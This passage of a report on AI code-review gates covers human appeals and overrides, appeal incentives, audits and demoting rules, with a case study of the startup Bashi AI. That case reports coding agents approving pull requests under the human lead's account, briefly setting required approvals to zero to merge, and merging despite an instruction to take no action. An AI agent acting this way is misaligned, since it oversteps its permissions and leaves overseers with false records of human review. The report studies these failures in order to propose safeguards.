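Lee's rule for when a model should reconsider also applies to people. Suppose the person hearing appeals is as good as the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested, and so lifts 49% of wrongful blocks and 26% of correct ones. If 60 of 100 disputed blocks are correct, this person lifts about 20 wrongful blocks and 16 correct ones, a slight improvement. If 70 are correct, the figures are about 15 and 18, and the appeals do more harm than good. The appeals break even when about 65% of disputed blocks are correct, or at a lower percentage if missed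 defects are worse than wrongful blocks. Someone who only rereads what the AI reviewer read may therefore add nothing, though they should do much better if they open the gateway's code.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Human review can also fail because an AI agent submits the decision in a person's name. Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, builds software for analysing loans. For a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved every change to its main code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) tested whether the records could prove this. Manji, the company's technical lead, was running many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

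From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 pull requests into the main code, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every one had passed the required check and had an approval from a second account, so GitHub's records showed no failure of the gate.

| Account that opened the pull request | Account whose approval counted | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| The technical lead's | An engineer's | 185 |
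| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | Only the technical lead's | 71 |

Manji compared these records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. In all 71 cases in the last row, an agent had submitted the approval. In 57 of them, the change also showed signs that another agent had helped write the code, although the record showed two people checking each other's work.

Some of the approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others rested on an agent's own review. Manji didn't record which were which, so nobody can now find out. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the live product.

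The other 192 approvals don't prove close human review either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to post them.

The agents' access also let them turn off the approval requirement. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency, agents repeatedly lifted the requirement for a single merge, then restored it. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges broke the approval rule in these ways. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. A faulty script also wrongly recorded four merges as having passed their tests.

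On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, six of them before the required check had started. This broke no rule, because the agent merged them into working copies that the gate didn't cover, and the combined change later went through the gate properly. But GitHub's history shows the technical lead making all seven merges.

Bashi AI is one very small company, and Manji audited a process that Manji ran. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence. The counts come from GitHub's records, though, and any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap without noticing it.

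### Separate identities and protected settings

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own accounts and keep the power to approve for people. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub an account that may open pull requests may also review them. The team also has to change which approvals count, which it can do by listing only people as code owners and requiring an owner's approval. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't meet the requirement.

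The second remedy is to let only people change the gate's settings. Written instructions are a poor substitute. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections that agents later received, 35 were written instructions that no software enforced.

Manji also recommends logging every change to the settings, including who made it and why, and recording who made each decision. An agent must not be able to write that record itself. The same should apply to appeals and overrides. If the AI reviewer, or an agent working for the author, can use the security engineer's account, a ruling in the engineer's name is weak evidence that the engineer made it.

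Bashi AI had not tried most of these remedies when Manji wrote, and agents were still using the lead's account. Even if the remedies work, they can show only that a person pressed the button. Manji therefore suggests that teams state what an approval means and regularly ask reviewers what they actually read.

### What a reviewer needs

UK law asks whether human involvement was meaningful, but a team has to turn that into working conditions.

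A reviewer needs enough time to look beyond the AI's report. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but a reviewer who has to decide an appeal every five minutes will struggle to do more than agree with the AI.

A team can free up this time by having people review fewer changes. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a team that now lets some changes merge with only an AI's approval. People still review every change to how the product stores data or connects to other programs, because mistakes there are the hardest to reverse. The policy was less than a week old when the piece was written, so it was too early to know how well it worked.

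The reviewer's competence also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' comments, suggests that reviewing skill grows with practice and that automated or shallow review erodes it. If so, a team that leaves all its routine reviews to an AI may eventually have nobody skilled enough to judge an appeal, so the people who hear appeals should probably keep doing some ordinary reviews.

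Access to evidence lets a reviewer find something the AI missed. Both of Bashi AI's engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. One engineer found that a test failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automatic check had passed.

The reviewer's disagreement must also have an effect. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving, because the gate can enforce that request.

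### Whether to see the AI's verdict first

A reviewer who starts with the AI's report may check only the places it flags. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who received an AI's review kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 points it raised and mostly stayed near the lines it had marked. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviews without AI help. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they first made their own provisional decision.

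Deciding first doesn't fully protect reviewers. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so and still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays also judged before they saw the AI's view. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). This fall was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the order alone. In the trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, diagnosis improved whether doctors consulted the AI first or second.

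The person hearing an appeal already knows that the AI blocked the work, but the team can hold back the AI's reasoning for a few minutes. It could give the security engineer the code, access to the gateway and a neutral question, such as "Who can cancel a payment through this function?" The security engineer writes down an answer and the evidence for it, then reads the AI reviewer's report and the author's reply. The engineer still has to read the report before ruling, because the AI may have found a route that the engineer overlooked. The extra step is worth the time for a payment fix, but probably not for a dispute about a page layout.

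### Who answers for the release

Suppose the engineer and the colleague on night duty override the block at 3 a.m., and a stranger then cancels a payment. The two colleagues are responsible for the decision to release the fix, given what they knew and could have checked. The platform team is responsible for using an AI reviewer that can't see the gateway, and the managers are responsible for scheduling no security engineer for that hour.

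The last person to act can easily get all the blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but Green places more of the responsibility on the people who chose the system.

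Responsibility also depends on having had a real choice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions, and it links these conditions to moral responsibility. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had such a choice. When a team makes someone sign overrides they can't realistically refuse, the signature does little more than record who signed.

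Fear of blame can stop people from using even a real power. If the security engineer clears the finding and a stranger cancels payments, everyone can see who made the decision. Upholding a wrongful block lets the double charges continue, but people will blame the original bug or the AI reviewer, so it is safer for the engineer even when it is worse for the shop. The engineers on duty at 3 a.m. have the same incentive to wait until morning, even though waiting allows 900 more double charges. After a few such nights, engineers may stop using their right to override.

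The shop can make keeping a block and lifting it more equal choices by recording the name of whoever decides in either case. When something goes wrong, investigators should ask what that person could have known at the time and examine harmful delays as seriously as harmful releases. Rules agreed in advance also help. If the shop has already decided that two people may release an urgent fix after 15 minutes without an answer, the engineers who do so are following company policy, and the managers who approved it share responsibility for the result.

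## What appeal and override rates show, and how to correct the gate

Even if most of the AI reviewer's blocks were right, the shop's engineers could override half of them and win four out of five of their appeals. The managers therefore couldn't conclude from those two figures alone that most blocks are wrong.

### How many blocks are right

The share of blocks that are right depends on the defect rate *d* (the share of changes that are faulty), the detection rate *r* (the share of faulty changes that the reviewer blocks) and the false alarm rate *f* (the share of good changes that it blocks):

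share of blocks that are right = *rd* ÷ (*rd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

Among 1,000 changes with *d* = 5%, *r* = 80% and *f* = 3%, 50 are faulty, and the reviewer blocks 40 of them and misses 10. It also blocks 28.5 of the 950 good changes on average. So 40 of the 68.5 blocks, or 58%, are right. The share is this low despite a false alarm rate of 3% because there are 19 good changes for every faulty one.

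The share of blocks that are correct can fall even if the reviewer stays the same. Cloudflare lets engineers run its AI reviewer on their own machines before they submit a change, which should remove some faults early. If the shop did this and its defect rate fell to 1%, the gate would correctly block 8 of every 1,000 changes and wrongly block 29.7. Only 21% of blocks would be correct, and engineers would probably complain more, even though fewer faults would reach the gate.

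For the same reason, test results can make a reviewer look better than it will be in use. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 205 of the AI reviewers' 232 rejections, or 88%, were of faulty changes. But 55 of the 90 changes in the experiment, or 61%, were faulty. By their count, about 17% of the AI-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail stricter ones. If 17% of the changes under review were faulty, and the reviewers' detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about half of their rejections would be of faulty changes.

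### The same override rate, with half the protection

Overrides reduce the number of faults the gate stops. If engineers override 20% of the 40 correct blocks, the gate still stops 32 faulty changes, but if they override 60%, it stops 16. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because it also includes overrides of wrongful blocks.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right blocks | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
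| Overrides of wrongful blocks | 26 of 28.5 | 10 of 28.5 |
| Override rate, as a share of all blocks | 50% | 50% |
| Faulty changes still stopped | 32 | 16 |
| Good changes still held up | 2.5 | 18.5 |

Team A's engineers seem to know which blocks are wrong. Team B's do worse than chance, which could happen if the people in the greatest hurry make more mistakes and override more often. A dashboard showing only the override rate would show no difference between the two teams.

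### Who bothers to appeal

Reversal rates are even harder to interpret, because authors choose which blocks to appeal. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell models this choice in the courts and explains why they let the losing side decide whether to appeal, rather than having a higher court pick cases to recheck. He argues that losers often know something about whether the court made a mistake. If appealing is worthwhile mainly for people with a good case, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing few cases. That may be cheaper than making every trial more careful.

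In the model, a person appeals when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the effort of appealing. Suppose that winning an appeal saves someone five hours of rewriting a blocked change. Someone who was wrongly blocked has an 80% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth four hours on average. Someone who was rightly blocked has a 15% chance, perhaps because the person hearing the appeal can make mistakes, so an appeal is worth 45 minutes on average.

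| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | Appeals per 1,000 changes | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Everyone | 68.5 | 42% |
| 1 hour | Only authors of good changes | 28.5 | 80% |
| 6 hours | Nobody | 0 | None to report |

The AI reviewer makes exactly the same blocks in all three rows. The reversal rates that social media platforms publish have the same weakness.

If the burden of appealing is set well, therefore, mainly people with a good case will appeal. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (Shavell, 1996) shows that a fee can deter weak cases when the burden is so light that everyone appeals, and a subsidy can bring back strong ones when it is so heavy that nobody does. In the example, adding 50 minutes to the 10-minute form is enough to deter the weak cases. A software team could add that time by asking for evidence, such as a link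 to the code that refutes the finding. This should work better than a flat fee, because an author with a good case can usually find the evidence faster than an author without one. For the payment fix, the engineer only has to link to the gateway.

Deadlines can upset this arrangement in two ways. If a manager has promised customers a feature by tonight, getting it merged may be worth 20 hours of work to its author. A 15% chance of winning is then worth three hours, so even people whose changes are faulty will spend the hour it takes to appeal. But if the ruling won't arrive until tomorrow, winning is worth nothing, and an author whose code was fine will rewrite it to get past the reviewer.

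Fear has a simpler effect, which is to discourage appeals. Suppose an engineer's manager regards appeals as troublemaking, and the engineer would give up five hours to avoid annoying the manager. A one-hour appeal is then as unattractive as six hours of work, and the engineer won't file one even with an 80% chance of winning. In Shavell's terms, a subsidy worth between two and five and a quarter hours would restore the right incentive. One form of subsidy would be to let a colleague file the appeal under the colleague's own name. But the same subsidy would lead confident engineers to appeal everything. Without it, appeals will come mostly from people who aren't afraid of their managers, whether or not they have the better cases.

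In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz (1995) makes a more theoretical objection. If only people with good cases appeal, a sensible judge will notice this and rule for everyone who appeals. People with bad cases will then appeal too, and appeals will no longer separate good cases from bad ones. Shavell answers that procedural rules should forbid judges to treat the appeal itself as evidence. A software team needs a similar rule, because a security engineer could easily assume that someone wouldn't have appealed unless she was sure.

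Real courts don't sort cases this neatly. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, puts the share of American appeals that fail at about three-quarters. One reason is that people who appeal don't pay the whole cost. In Shavell's example, an appeal costs $100,000, of which the person appealing pays $40,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appeal is worthwhile for that person if the chance of success is above 16%, but for society only if it is above 40%. Similarly, someone whose change is blocked doesn't pay for the security engineer's time, which can make appeals too frequent. But that person also has no reason to count the benefit to the next ten engineers, who would otherwise get the same wrongful block, and this can make appeals too rare.

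Shavell suggests letting people choose a short preliminary review, after which the court decides whether to hear the full appeal. If this review costs $20,000 in the example, it is the best choice when the chance of success is between 23% and 69%. Above 69%, going straight to the full appeal is better. When an AI reviewer blocks code, a security engineer could spend five minutes on the author's evidence before deciding whether to spend an hour on the code itself.

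### Cloudflare's 288 overrides

Of its figures, Cloudflare is proudest of its count of 288 "break glass" comments, which equals 0.6% of the 48,095 pull requests. The AI reviewer never blocked most of those pull requests, so 0.6% is not the share of blocks that people overrode.

Cloudflare doesn't publish enough data to calculate the share of blocked pull requests that were overridden. The closest figure to a count of blocks is the 7,425 critical findings. If each was on a different pull request, the 288 overrides would be about 4% of blocked pull requests. But unfixed findings are counted again at each review. If each critical finding was counted 2.7 times, the average number of reviews per pull request, there would be 2,750 distinct findings and the override rate would be about 10%. If each blocked pull request also had three distinct critical findings, the rate would be about 31%.

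Even that range depends on generous assumptions. Some blocks may involve no critical finding, and the breakdown by severity is incomplete. Authors can also get past the reviewer by replying "won't fix", which doesn't add to the 288. Some of the 288 may not have followed a block, since an engineer in a hurry can use "break glass" before the AI has found anything.

To publish a usable rate, Cloudflare would have to count each blocked pull request once and record how the block ended. The author might have changed the code, persuaded the AI reviewer, replied "won't fix", used "break glass" or abandoned the work.

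### Whether a low rate means accuracy or resignation

A low override rate could mean that the blocks are nearly always right, or that engineers find it easier to comply than to argue.

The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Of the developers who answered, 35% said AI review comments were inaccurate at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that make no sense but look plausible, so people change their code to match and introduce problems. However, 45% of developers said the comments got no reaction at least half the time. The survey asked about comments, and more developers may give in when the AI can block their changes.

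High appeal and override rates are also ambiguous, because people object to correct findings too. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a check on the use of a function that inserts values into text. About once a week, somebody reported that the check was wrong. Each time, the check was right and the person had misunderstood which placeholders the function accepts. The team reworded the message to name the one valid placeholder, and the reports stopped. If the team had trusted the complaints, it would have removed a good check.

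Changed code is weak evidence as well. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion doesn't show that anyone repaired the fault. Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, tested this for AutoCommenter, an AI reviewer at Google. In half of 6,000 cases, the AI's comment no longer appeared on the final version of the code. The researchers read 40 of those cases and found that the author had fixed the issue in 80%, so they estimated that authors fixed the issue in about 40% of all cases. That at least shows how often authors found a comment worth following, but after a block they may change the code only because they can't merge it otherwise.

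### Auditing blocks, passes and overrides

A more reliable method is to pick decisions at random and have a competent person find out which were right. The sample has to include blocks that nobody disputed, because engineers may have given up on appealing. Suppose they appeal 5% of blocks. The appeals process is failing if auditors find that 40% of all blocks are wrongful, but it may be working well if they find that 4% are.

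By auditing 100 random blocks, the shop could estimate the share that are right to within about ten percentage points. Auditing changes that the AI reviewer passed takes much more work. In the example of 1,000 changes, about 930 pass and only 10 of those are faulty, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in three. The shop could sample more heavily from risky code, such as payments, and correct for the heavier sampling when it estimates totals. It could also plant known faults in test changes and count how many the AI reviewer catches. If overrides are as rare as at Cloudflare, somebody can read them all.

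The auditors can be wrong too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six AI reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels. That figure fell to 5.9% after the study excluded programs with doubtful labels and checked the disputed ones against the written requirements. Many of the supposedly correct programs had real faults, including 79 that had passed a first round of checks. If the shop's auditors only glance at blocked changes, they will probably miss such faults and make the AI reviewer look worse than it is.

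If auditors save time by checking only the cases in which a person and the AI disagree, their corrections can only favour the AI. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked the labels on all 90 of their changes and revised 11. Three of those 11 labels were for changes that everybody had counted as correct until somebody found an input that broke them.

Auditors should also make their own judgment before they learn what the author thought. At Google, Vijayvergiya and colleagues had 15 developers rate about 370 of AutoCommenter's comments without seeing the original reactions. The raters found 60% useful, compared with 54% among the developers who had received them. The sample was not random, though, because it included only comments that somebody had reacted to, and people explicitly react to only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review.

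### Replaying past incidents

A team can also test its AI reviewer on changes it already knows were harmful. *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had OpenAI's Codex review them as if they were new. Datadog then asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the feedback would have made a difference. They said yes in more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. All of these changes had already passed the company's code review, so Codex found faults that the original reviewers had missed.

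This is useful evidence about missed defects, but not about wrongful blocks. A reviewer that objected to every change would have done at least as well. The engineers also knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have at the time. The account comes from the company that sells Codex, and it doesn't include the number of other comments Codex made on the same changes.

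The shop could fix most of this by mixing the harmful changes with ordinary changes from the same weeks that have caused no trouble since. It would count how many of each kind the AI reviewer blocks, and have people judge the findings without knowing which changes were harmful. The reviewer should see the code only as it stood at the time, because a later version may contain the repair. Shen and colleagues took this precaution and also cut off internet access, although a model may still have memorized public code during training.

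Replay is particularly useful before a team updates the model or its instructions, because the team can run the old and new versions on the same past changes and see which blocks appear or disappear. The team should set some incidents aside while it adjusts the instructions. Otherwise, the reviewer may improve only on the faults the team was examining.

### How Google's code analysers lost their place

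Google had a procedure for acting on such results long before language models reviewed code. It used code analysers, programs that looked for known patterns of mistakes. According to Sadowski and colleagues, each finding had a "Not useful" button, which sent a report to the analyser's maintainers. Human reviewers could click "Please fix" instead. If an analyser's "Not useful" clicks exceeded 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the central team switched the analyser off until its maintainers had improved it. In 2018 people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

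Google allowed checks that only commented on code to have up to 10% "effective false positives", meaning findings that led developers to take no useful action. It allowed none for checks that stopped the program from compiling, and those had to concern correctness rather than style. The shop's AI reviewer, with 42% of its blocks wrongful, would fail both standards. A language model probably couldn't meet the second standard across all the kinds of judgement it makes, but a team could still insist on a much lower false-positive rate for blocks than for comments.

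Google's book about its engineering practices warns that letting developers mute an analyser can hide its faults. The company's code review tool once let each developer hide the results of analysers they found annoying. When Google removed this setting, developers complained immediately, and their complaints led the company to hidden faults. One analyser for C++ was also running on files in another language and producing nonsense. Another, for web pages, was so rarely helpful that Google switched it off. "Won't fix" replies at Cloudflare could hide problems in the same way if nobody counts them.

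### Returning a rule to advice

With AI reviewers, teams can apply the same idea to individual rules. When the share of useful AutoCommenter comments stalled at 54%, Vijayvergiya and colleagues found that many of the bad ones came from a few rules. Suppressing 17 of these rules raised the historical figure to 66%. They then suppressed five more and rewrote the summaries of the most common rules, which brought the figure to their 80% target. Some early complaints concerned a Python rule that had changed after much of the training data was written. Filtering out comments based on that rule took effect immediately, whereas retraining the model would have taken much longer.

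*BitsAI-CR* (2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, also removes rules that are accurate but not worth developers' time. The company measures how often developers later change the lines a rule flagged, and drops the rule if they rarely do. That makes sense for comments, but before dropping a rule from a gate, the company would need to check whether developers are ignoring something dangerous.

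All of this requires knowing which rule caused each block. The permanent identifiers in Cloudflare's standards make this easier. According to Reimann, they stay the same when people update a standard, so Cloudflare can track one requirement across systems over time. A team that copies this should also record the version of the text, or it could blame a corrected rule for blocks that the old wording caused. Findings that rest on a model's general judgement have no such identifier, so the team would need to sort them into categories, such as missing permission checks or slow queries.

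Suppose the shop does this and finds that all 68.5 blocks come from two categories.

| Category | Right blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission checks | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Slow queries | 13 | 25.5 | 34% |

Making the slow-query check advisory again would remove 25.5 of the 28.5 wrongful blocks. The gate would stop 27 faulty changes instead of 40, but the other 13 would still get a comment. If engineers act on those comments as often as OpenAI's engineers do, they would fix about seven of the 13 faults. That is probably a good trade if slow queries are easy to notice and repair, but not if each of the 13 faults could take the shop offline.

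The payment fix calls for a different correction. The permission rule is usually right, so the team should keep it and give the AI reviewer access to the gateway's code. The team then has to check that the correction worked, because 17% of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said that AI reviewers repeated mistakes at least half the time even when told not to.

Teams should be careful about judging a rule on only a few blocks. If 80% of a rule's blocks are right, there is about a 3% chance that at least three of its first four will be wrongful. Among 100 such rules, about three would do this badly by chance. A team could make a rule advisory temporarily after a few bad blocks, but it should audit more cases before removing the rule.

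In principle, people could turn a rule in Cloudflare's system back into advice by moving its whole standard from "enforced" to "approved", or by changing MUST to SHOULD in one sentence. Reimann describes how standards are promoted but not how they are demoted. Somebody needs clear authority to demote rules, and it shouldn't be the platform team alone if managers judge that team by its reversal rate. The team could lower that rate by demoting useful rules, or by making appeals so tedious that people stop filing them.

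Demoting a rule to advice also helps the team learn whether the changes it flags cause harm. When the AI reviewer blocks a change and the author rewrites it, nobody finds out whether the original would have. If the rule only warns, some authors will merge their changes anyway, and the team can compare how those changes turn out with how the rest do. If the changes merged despite warnings keep causing incidents, the team has a strong case for letting the rule block changes again.
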